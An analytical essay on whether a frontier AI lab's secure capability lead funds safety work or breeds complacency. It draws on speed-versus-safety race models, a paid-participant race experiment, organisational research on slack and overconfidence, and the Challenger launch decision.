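# Whether a Secure Lead in Frontier AI Funds Safety or Breeds Complacency

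## What a secure lead is and the two claims about it

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and many writers on AI safety regard that competition as a danger in itself, because a lab with a rival close behind has a reason to cut its testing short. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out this reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They say responsible development involves testing a system while building it, studying its likely social effects, dropping projects that fail a high bar of safety, and delaying release until the evidence is good enough. All of this takes money and time, and a company loses more by it when being first is more valuable.

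If close competitors push a lab to cut corners, a lab with a secure lead should cut fewer. Askell and colleagues make roughly this point in a footnote about perpetual races, in which firms compete to stay ahead and there is no finish line. They conclude that the front-runner has less reason to give up safety for speed as its lead over second place grows. But people have long suspected that firms without serious rivals grow slow, careless and overconfident, and a careless firm leading AI development could do a great deal of harm.

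A lead is the distance between the most capable developer and the next, measured in months or in points on a capability index. The lead is secure if the leader does not expect to lose it while carrying out a safety measure that slows its development. A two-month lead is therefore secure for a three-week pause but not for a six-month one. The leader's margin is the time, compute, money and staff it could give up without losing first place.

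### The two claims as causal chains

The reinvestment claim has four steps:

lead → margin → safety reinvestment → lower risk

Safety reinvestment means using the margin for work or delay that lowers the chance or size of harm. Suppose a lab is six months ahead. It could hold back a finished model for four months, look for dangerous behaviour, repair what it finds, and still release first. The rival might speed up, or the repairs might not work, but the most likely failure is that the lab doesn't use its margin for safety at all. A lead removes one reason to neglect safety, but the lab still needs a reason to invest in it, such as conviction, law, or fear of scandal.

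The complacency claim starts from the same place:

lead → sense of security → weaker effort and vigilance → higher risk

Complacency here means a loss of vigilance or effort because past success makes failure seem unlikely. A lead may not lead to complacency, because a lab that watches its rivals release new models every few weeks may never feel secure. The claim that complacency raises risk is even less certain, because losing effort and losing vigilance can affect risk differently. A lab that only works less hard at making its models powerful may be safer.

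A lab can trade its lead for safety work only if the lead really exists. If it gives up four months when it is only two months ahead, it loses first place, and the risk then depends largely on how careful the new leader is. But a lab can become complacent just by feeling secure, even when its lead is thin or already gone. Short, uncertain leads therefore weaken the claim that a lead funds safety more than the claim that it breeds complacency.

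Both claims can also be true of one company. A lab might pay for a large safety staff out of its margin and then stop asking whether the work is any good because the size of the staff is reassuring.

### Expansion, the third use of a margin

A leader can instead use its margin for expansion, meaning products, growth or a still larger lead. Expansion differs from safety reinvestment because it does not lower risk, and from complacency because it takes hard work and close attention.

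Expansion offers a different explanation for a leader's neglect of safety. A lab might understand the dangers of its models and still put its next block of computing power into a new product, because the product makes money and the safety work does not. Askell and colleagues give reasons to expect this from a company that cares only about profit, an assumption they do not believe is true of AI companies but treat as something like a worst case. Customers usually reward safe products, but they cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI model is. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product. Where no law makes the developer liable, it bears the cost of extra safety while much of the benefit goes to others. Their example is facial recognition. Microsoft had described how people could abuse the technology but doubted that the market would pay anyone to prevent it, and it asked governments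 for rules that would oblige every company to invest in safeguards.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes the point more formally. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first but leaves less for safety. When every firm has more resources, the expected arrival of AGI always comes sooner, but whether the chance of catastrophe rises or falls depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Because the extra resources go to every firm and not to a leader alone, the model doesn't directly test either claim about leads. It does show that richer firms can be more dangerous even when each deliberately chooses its split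 between speed and safety.

Evidence of danger might prompt a complacent lab to act, but an expanding lab may already have that evidence and would need different incentives, such as liability or regulation. The two kinds of lab are hard to tell apart at any one moment, partly because a lab can always say that it is growing now to pay for safety later.

### Slowness, carelessness and overconfidence

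Complacency itself has three parts, and critics of secure firms tend to run them together:

- Slowness is a weaker capability push, meaning less effort to make models more capable.
- Carelessness is a weakening of checks: shorter testing, looser security, fewer people with the power to stop a release.
- Overconfidence is a misjudgment of the danger, so that the lab believes its models or its safeguards to be safer than they are.

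Carelessness raises risk because more faults get through. Overconfidence raises it by leading to bad decisions. An overconfident lab may run every test on its list and still release a model too early, because it interprets the results too favorably or never thought to test for the failure that matters.

Slowness, by contrast, gives everyone longer to prepare, because dangerous capabilities arrive later if the leader pushes less hard. A toy calculation shows how a slower push and weaker checks can offset each other. Let the hazard (the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet) be proportional to $p/c$, where $p$ is the capability push and $c$ the strength of the checks. If both fall by a fifth, the hazard stays the same. If the push falls by a third and the checks by a tenth, the hazard drops by about a quarter. If the push falls by a tenth and the checks by a third,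 it rises by 35%. Nobody knows the true relationship, and it is surely more complicated than a ratio, but any version in which push adds to the danger and checks reduce it will behave somewhat like this.

Evidence that successful firms become sluggish does not by itself show that they become dangerous. But a sluggish lab may be as slow at safety research as at everything else. The benefit of slowness also depends on what rivals do, because a leader that moves slowly for long enough will lose its lead.

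### Measuring a lead

One widely used yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field. The index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, which allows comparisons even after models have got close to full marks on the older tests. Epoch fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results on each benchmark. In a simple form, a model of capability $C$ has an expected score of

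$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(C-d)}}$$

where $d$ is the capability at which a model gets half marks and $s$ is the steepness of the curve. The scale has arbitrary units, with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, fixed at 150. Since April 2024 the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, which makes one point worth roughly three and a half weeks.

A lead on such an index differs from market share, revenue or cash. Google has long been one of the most profitable companies in the world, yet its models trailed between February and October 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, scored 157, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released at about the same time, scored 169. Flash is Google's lighter line, so some of that gap may reflect what Google chose to release. Google had plenty of what organisation studies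 call slack, resources beyond what a firm needs to keep running, but it had no margin because it had no capability lead. It could hire as many safety researchers as it liked, but it could not delay its models without falling further behind.

Having the most users does not guarantee a lead either. ChatGPT was the world's most popular chatbot in December 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 after an internal "code red", an emergency call on the company's resources. *AI Roundup 148* interpreted this as an acknowledgment that OpenAI was no longer the only company setting the pace.

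### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has held first place for nearly as long since. The next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to the middle of 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. That is long enough for a pause of a few weeks, such as OpenAI and Anthropic each made in parts of their training in 2026, but not for a delay of half a year.

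The count is of models, though, and a lab that replaces its own leading model with a better one keeps its lead. Labs have therefore stayed in front for longer than seven weeks on average. Some of the changes in the lead may also be noise, because in the autumn of 2026 the top models were two or three points apart and the estimates themselves moved by about as much. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but by late October Epoch put them at 169 and 166. Epoch has since revised its method, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new version as better at stating uncertainty and comparing models.

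Other measures are no more stable. In September 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported that Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61, then by 57 to 55, and then tied with it at 53, although the models had not changed. Which model leads also depends on the field. Lee found Astra ahead overall and in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

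At the start of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI share first place in frontier AI, with Google not far behind. All three labs released new flagships within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable, and before the end of the month Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the two labs' best public models as tied at about 174. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, taking first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted that Fable leads that index only at its most expensive setting, and that one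 setting lower there is a tie at 62. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark. Anthropic is ahead commercially, with annualised revenue that Parekh puts at $81 billion, compared with about $70 billion for OpenAI.

Public scores leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* notes that leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. OpenAI has one such model, and Parekh reports that it predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, though the measure cannot be compared cleanly across companies. A lab can see its own unreleased work but can only guess at its rivals', so it is hard for any leader to know that its lead is secure.

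The longest leads have belonged to a country rather than a single lab. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. That is enough time for a serious delay, but a lab that delayed alone would lose its place to another American lab. The American labs could use the lead only by slowing down together, which is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe.

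Askell and colleagues also cited earlier work suggesting that perpetual races tend to end with one entrenched leader. Frontier AI has not produced one so far. The only long lead on record is OpenAI's year in front with GPT-4, and one case cannot show what secure leaders generally do. So most of the evidence on both claims has to come from formal models, experiments, and companies and industries where leaders stayed in front for longer.

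## Race models and an experiment on how leaders choose between speed and safety

A race model is a mathematical model in which competitors trade speed against safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early one for AI, and much of the later work refers back to it. The model makes the reinvestment claim precise because it includes a rule for how much safety a leader will choose, given the size of its lead.

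### How much safety a lead buys

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$ enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

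Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below $s - \Delta$. Overtaking would then give the second team a payoff of just under $s - \Delta$. Staying behind gives it $(1-e)s$. So it overtakes when

$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

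The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking this, so it chooses $\Delta/e$, capped at 1. It would lose the race if it took more precautions, and taking fewer would add needless risk because it would win anyway.

Take a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win and would get no more than by staying behind. The leader therefore settles on 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The same rule gives the chance of disaster for other leads and enmities:

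| Lead $\Delta$ | $e = 0.25$ | $e = 0.5$ | $e = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The model measures the lead in units of safety, so a lead of 1 would be long enough to go from no precautions to total safety. How much safety work the leader can do depends on the rival's fear of disaster as well as on the length of the lead. Suppose total safety took six months of extra work. A two-month lead would then be a third of a unit, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader would reach a safety level of two thirds, which means four months of safety work. It would have time for this because the second team, which also fears a disaster, would spend two months on its own precautions. At an enmity of 1, the second team would take no precautions, and the leader would have time for only two months of safety work.

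Enmity depends partly on how much the loser stands to lose, so firms could reduce it by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If every firm pledges half, and regards the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as one of about 0.31. A leader with a lead of 0.2 then chooses a safety level of 0.64, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 36%.

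A crowded field raises the risk of disaster because it makes large leads rarer. In their model, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five shrinks the expected gap between the top two from a third to a sixth and raises the average chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

### Leads that the leader cannot see

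All of this assumes the leader knows how far ahead it is. If each team knows only its own capability, a lead no longer affects what the leader does. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and the same maximum of 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6 whether its rival's capability is 0.89 or 0.1. If it knew its rival's capability, it would take almost no precautions with the rival at 0.89 and every precaution with the rival at 0.1.

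Frontier labs are probably closer to the version of the race model with private knowledge, because they have unreleased models. A lab might have a lead long enough to allow a serious delay and never find out.

More openness may not always help. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the safest race is one where teams don't know even their own capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied the same question for states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. According to Emery-Xu's summary, rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less, but rivals who learn that they are close may cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge, except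 in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

### Laggards who cut corners

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the second team never wins, so its carelessness does no harm. The second team can win in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which makes a lead look less reassuring.

In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each starts at some level of knowledge and may learn more over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The benefit of waiting is that a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any risk.

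In this model, a laggard can win only by gambling. In one numerical example, a laggard that deploys the best version it can build causes a disaster 11% of the time. If it first caught up with the leader, it could deploy something equally capable at a risk of 1%, because by then it would understand the technology better. Whether it gambles depends on its enmity, meaning how much it hates to lose, and on how well its cruder technology works. If the product of the two is above a certain threshold, a race with a leader and a laggard is more dangerous than a tie. Below the threshold, the laggard waits and a tie is more dangerous, unless enmity is so low that neither side takes any risk.

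Even a leader inclined to be careful may respond by using its lead to move faster. A disaster caused by the laggard would harm the leader too, so the leader has a reason to end the race before that happens, and the surest way to do that is to deploy early.

In a hostile race, risk may rise as one side pulls ahead and fall again once the other is too far behind to have a chance. Stafford and colleagues find that risk is often lowest when the laggard has no chance. They also expect that in a race without a fixed finish line, where the laggard eventually gives up, corner-cutting would be worst when the laggard is close to giving up. If they are right, a lab would pass through a period of higher risk on its way to a secure lead.

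*Safety Not Guaranteed* is about great powers, so it may describe American and Chinese developers better than two American labs, which presumably mind losing to each other less. The model also has only three levels of knowledge, so it cannot be used to estimate how many months behind a laggard must be before it stops gambling.

Rivals have even more influence in Polborn's (2025) model. All the competitors end up at the same level of activity, even if some value the prize much more than others, and only the most reckless one determines which levels can last. A conscientious leader would make no difference unless it was also the most reckless competitor, which is unlikely. This result would not apply to a leader whose rivals had dropped out, because the danger in the model requires at least two competitors.

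### The number of firms and what they can spend

Another odd property of Polborn's model is that adding competitors makes everyone less reckless. A year later, Polborn, Bueno de Mesquita and a third co-author reached the opposite conclusion with a different model, the one in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When they hold the industry's total resources fixed and split them among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the chance of catastrophe, given that AGI arrives, goes up.

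The critical market size in the model is the number of firms at which reaching AGI stops being worth it. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from AGI even after allowing for the danger. With more, the expected value of AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda, one of the three, explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

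The effect of extra money also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the cutoff. When there are few firms, giving each of them more money can lower the risk, because they spend some of it on safety as well as on faster development, but when there are many, it raises the risk. This is probably because a firm has a reason to protect a prize it values, and much less reason when it is racing only because the others are. The cutoff must depend on how valuable AGI is and how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody can measure either well enough to say which side of it the industry is on now.

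This reasoning concerns the number of firms, so a lead matters only if it changes that number. A leader so far ahead that its rivals give up would move the industry toward having few firms, where spare money tends to help. Even a very rich leader would not have this effect if its rivals stayed in the race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convince the others that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, the others' best response is to slow down as well. Convincing them is hard, because a firm would gain by making the promise and then breaking it.

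### An experiment with paid participants

Race models show what a perfectly calculating leader would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how real people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online were paired, and each played a company racing against the other's. Each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2.

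Only a player who won or tied for first could be penalized for taking risks. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all the points from the race, depending on the version of the game. Choosing it half the time halved that chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both cases. They also expected a participant's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict behaviour in the race, but it did not. In the version with a 10% maximum risk, which they added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

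They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants from the second round on. The clearest was that participants imitated their opponents. When the race was level and a participant had just played Safe, someone with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after an opponent's Safe move would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. This fits the idea that players pick up both restraint and recklessness from their opponents.

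The paper's abstract also states that being ahead reduces Unsafe play, but the evidence for this is weak. In the fullest version of the analysis, each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296 with a p-value of 0.048, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold. Without a control for the participant's first choice in the game, the coefficient is −0.238 and the p-value is 0.113. A third version, which follows the method that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, gives a coefficient of −0.286 and a p-value of 0.064. The three estimates are similar, but neither the second nor the third would establish the effect on its own.

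More importantly, those coefficients apply only when both players chose Safe in the round before. The analysis allows the effect of a lead to vary with what the players had just done, and adding up the relevant coefficients gives a different answer in each case. The last column shows the chance that a participant chooses Unsafe when one step ahead, if it would have been 50% with the race level:

| Participant's last choice | Opponent's last choice | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
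|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 55% |

A lead seems to make people who were already playing safely less inclined to take risks. It doesn't do this for people who had just taken a risk, and may make them slightly bolder. The evidence for this difference between the two groups (p = 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for the effect on safe players alone. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimate a single effect of a lead for everyone, it is slightly positive (0.065 or 0.106, neither significant at the usual level), which is roughly the average that the two groups' different responses would produce.

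Everyone moved at the same two speeds, so a player could lead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, and a lead of one step took two more Unsafe choices. The people in front were therefore already the bigger risk-takers. That may hide some of the calming effect, because the analysis controls for only a player's first and most recent choices. The paper also reports that winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers, but the rules guarantee this, so it isn't evidence of how being in front affects people.

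Real labs can also get ahead through better researchers or more computing power. All the leaders in Armstrong and colleagues' model are of this kind, but none in the experiment are. If a lab got ahead mainly by cutting corners, the lower half of the table is the better guide to it, though a small online game is limited evidence.

The incentives were also unusual. A participant who was certain to win a nine-round race in the 90% version would earn 1.4 points from one more Unsafe choice, but would add ten percentage points to the risk of losing about 110. Such a player had a strong reason to stop taking risks and would bear the whole loss from continuing, whereas a lab that causes a disaster may bear only a small part of the harm. However, participants could hardly ever be certain of winning, because they didn't know which round would be the last. The experiment therefore tests the effect of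 being ahead and provides little evidence about a secure lead.

### Being able to afford safety and wanting it

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader knows the exact chance of disaster, would lose everything in a disaster, and has no other use for extra speed once it is sure of winning. The size of its lead limits how safe it can be, and under these assumptions it uses the whole lead for precautions.

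A small change shows how much they matter. Suppose each unit of safety also costs the leader $b$ in products and growth that it gives up. Suppose too that the leader counts only a fraction $a$ of the chance of disaster, because it underestimates the danger or expects other people to bear most of the harm. Its payoff from winning with safety $s$ is then

$$1 - a(1 - s) - bs.$$

This rises with $s$ only if $a$ is greater than $b$. If $b$ is 0.2, a leader that counts half of the danger still uses its entire lead for safety, and one that counts a tenth of it takes no precautions. The length of the lead does not affect which of these happens. A more realistic version would include leaders that use part of their lead, but a longer lead would still have little effect on a leader that saw no point in the precautions.

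So the race models support only half of the reinvestment claim. They give good reasons to think that a leader with a visible lead and distant rivals could be careful without losing the race, but they assume from the start that it would choose to be careful.

Knowing about the danger may not be enough either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hit all the competitors alike. Each one bears that loss whether it moves first or waits, so the loss cancels out of its decision about when to deploy and deters no one, however large it is. Dziuda gives a similar explanation of why firms race for something with negative expected value. Both explanations depend on a rival who would otherwise cause the catastrophe. A leader with no serious rival would be choosing between causing a catastrophe and having none, so the danger should count in full in its decision.

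In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), self-interest alone is enough to make a leader pause for a time, because a disaster would permanently end its profits. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. A secure lead relieves only the pressure from rivals, so a lab that is impatient or expects others to suffer most of the damage would still have reasons to hurry.

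## How success and security can make an organisation careless

The race models assume a leader that weighs the danger correctly and acts accordingly. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have described several ways an organisation can stop doing this without anyone deciding to be careless. Managers may make less effort when they are under little pressure, and spare money may weaken their discipline. Past success may make them too sure of their methods. Small departures from safe practice can also build up until one of them causes an accident.

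### Weak pressure

In 1935 the economist John Hicks wrote, "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He thought that managers of a firm without rivals would rarely strain to earn every possible bit of profit. They could be comfortable with well below the maximum, so they would take part of their gain as an easier life.

In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, Leibenstein (1966) called the resulting waste X-inefficiency, meaning the gap between what a firm gets out of its staff and equipment and what it could get. Economists at the time measured the cost of monopoly through prices, and two American studies had put it at 0.07% and 0.01% of national product. Leibenstein thought they had missed most of it. If monopolies made up a third of the economy, and a lack of pressure raised their costs by only 0.3%, the loss would be 0.1% of national product, more than either estimate.

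Leibenstein had examples of much larger gaps. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for years one had nearly twice the labour productivity of the other. The less productive one improved only when new managers took over, with the same workers. In Britain, a study of 600 consulting jobs found that clients got back about twice what they paid in fees, yet few firms hired consultants. Leibenstein suspected that managers saw no need for advice while things were going reasonably well.

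Most of these examples show that firms could do better, but few show that they fell short because they lacked rivals. Leibenstein admitted that his evidence was spotty and that his cases might not be typical. His article drew fierce criticism, led by the economist George Stigler, as Perelman recounts in *Retrospectives* (2011). Stigler argued that managers who take life easier are choosing leisure over output, and that economists shouldn't call this waste because people value leisure. This objection changes little for safety, because the managers enjoy the leisure while other people bear much of the risk.

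For safety, the kind of work managers avoid matters more than the percentages. According to Leibenstein, when competitive pressure is light, people avoid hard effort, searching for information, and controlling what others do, and in return they feel less pressure and get on better with their colleagues. Less effort may only slow a frontier lab down. But managers who want an easier life also have a reason to avoid safety testing, which is largely a search for unwelcome information, and safety reviews, which are a way of controlling colleagues who want to release something.

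Leibenstein expected competition or adversity to push a comfortable organisation to try harder. Competition is an imperfect remedy for a lab, because slow development is more likely than weak testing to cost it ground to rivals. Adversity related to safety, such as a safety scandal or a near-accident, may work better. A demanding board or regulator could apply similar pressure before one happens. Economists have since tested the "quiet life" hypothesis statistically in banking and other industries, but they have usually looked at costs and effort rather than safety.

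### Slack

Richard Cyert and James March took a more favourable view of spare resources in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom must get enough from the firm to stay. Slack is whatever the firm has beyond what it needs to keep them, and it often takes the form of higher wages, higher dividends or lower prices than necessary.

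Slack builds up without planning in good years, when a firm's income rises faster than people's demands, and shrinks in bad years, when the firm can cut the extra payments without losing anyone it needs. It also funds projects that a tight budget would rule out. Cyert and March expected many of these to matter to a particular department without solving the firm's most urgent problem. Long-term safety research at a commercial lab could easily be such a project, so their theory offers some support for the reinvestment claim. But a safety team that depends on slack is vulnerable to cuts when the slack runs out, which may be just when the lab's rivals catch up and the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

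An organisation can just as easily spend its slack on expansion. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments* (Bradley, 2010) describes slack as discretionary money for new projects, better processes and new markets.

Cyert and March also argued that firms search for solutions mainly when they miss a target. A firm with plenty of slack misses fewer targets, so it may stop looking for problems. Nohria and Gulati (1996) tested a related idea in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* using data on 264 departments of two multinational companies. They measured slack by asking managers how much their department's output would suffer if it lost a tenth of its staff time or budget. A department that could lose either without harm had a lot of slack. Innovation rose with slack up to a point and then fell.

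Their explanation is that slack lets people try things that may not work, but also weakens discipline over existing projects. Nobody experiments when there is very little slack, but too much lets weak projects carry on because nobody needs the money back. In a second article, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?*, Nohria and Gulati (1997) linked excessive slack to complacency and lax controls.

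The surveys relied on managers' own judgments, but Terry Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, found a similar pattern between financial slack and research and development spending in the accounts of American listed firms from 1993 to 2011. The pattern held even in downturns. But research spending is not the same as innovation, and other researchers have found that slack helps, hurts or makes no difference.

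None of this work measured safety. If the same pattern holds for safety research, a lab would do best with some slack and a habit of closing projects that aren't working. Doubling the budget of a safety team that already had plenty might achieve very little. But nobody knows how much slack would be best for a frontier lab, and a lab with too little can't spare anyone to look for dangers that may not exist.

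### Learning from success

A firm can also become careless while working as hard as ever. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, studied what successful firms do when conditions change and their old strategy stops working. They looked at 25 American airlines and 125 trucking companies before and after the deregulation of their industries in 1978 and 1980. A firm counted as successful if it earned a higher return on sales than the industry median in the five years before deregulation, and as persistent if its strategy, judged by ratios such as marketing expenses per mile, varied little in the five years after.

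More successful firms persisted more. An airline one standard deviation above another in past success was 0.83 standard deviations higher in persistence, after allowing for size, range of customers and changes of chief executive. The figure for trucking firms was 0.24. Audia and colleagues also found that performance fell further at persistent firms, with coefficients of −0.82 for airlines and −0.13 for trucking, though the trucking result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

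The evidence that persistence did harm is weaker than it looks, because the analysis of falling performance did not control for past success. Firms with unusually high profits tend to fall back towards the average whatever they do, and here the most successful firms were also the most persistent. In a rough calculation from the published correlations, holding past success and size constant, the trucking coefficient shrinks to about zero and the airline coefficient to around −0.3, though 25 airlines are too few to be sure of the airline result. This problem does not affect the link from success to persistence.

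In the second study, an experiment, Audia and colleagues had 168 final-year university students each run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds. They gave some students, chosen at random, better advice at the start to make them more successful. For eight rounds, the way to grow was to spend heavily on advertising and sales staff. Then the government deregulated the market, growth slowed, and price cuts and alliances worked better. The more successful students were more likely to keep raising their advertising and sales spending, which hurt their profits, although the design of the game more or less guaranteed that it would. The advice also complicates the result, because the successful students may have been following it rather than what success had taught them.

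The students' answers to questions during the game suggest that success did not make them lazy. The successful students set higher goals and were more confident in their abilities. In each round, players could buy opinions from executives who had supported the company's founder in the past or from executives who had questioned his judgment. Successful players bought fewer opinions from the critics, although they did not look for less information overall. Most students noticed that the rules of the market had changed, but noticing made no difference to how long they stuck to the old strategy.

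This problem is more overconfidence than slowness, so a lab could have it even while its staff work long hours. Suppose a lab's tests have found the serious faults in each of its last five models. The lab will probably trust those tests on the sixth, even if that model can fail in a way they were not designed to detect. More testing of the same kind would not help. Audia and colleagues recommend that firms listen to critics, check whether the criticism is valid, and set goals they are not yet meeting. Boeing's executives, for example, stopped measuring their success by share of aircraft sales alone and began to look at how many of the aircraft in airlines' fleets were new. A lab that leads on capability could likewise set itself a safety target that it does not yet meet.

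Both studies involved a single abrupt change, and Audia and colleagues did not know whether the pattern would hold in high-technology industries that change constantly. Frontier labs may be less attached to old methods because they change them so often, or constant change may give them more chances to miss an important shift.

### Drift and the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, should have formed a seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had come to accept a fault they had known about for years:

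1. In 1977, tests showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, when the design required it to close. Engineers disagreed about how serious this was but concluded that the rings would still seal.
2. In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas damaged a primary ring. Nothing was supposed to touch the rings at all. Tests showed that a ring would seal even with nearly twice as much damage, so the flights went on.
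3. In 1984 the damage appeared on several more flights. The engineers now expected some of it and treated it as an acceptable risk.
4. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that hot gas had got past a primary ring and reached the backup. That April, a primary ring failed completely on another flight and the backup suffered damage too. NASA placed a formal restriction on further launches and then waived it before each one.
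5. On the night before the last launch, with a forecast near freezing, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of that earlier cold launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the launch went ahead at 36°F (2°C).

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. A group sees a departure from what it expected, finds an explanation, carries on without harm, and comes to treat the departure as normal. The next departure looks small because the group compares it with the last one rather than with the original design. The people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and believed they were being careful, so stricter obedience to the rules would not have prevented the accident.

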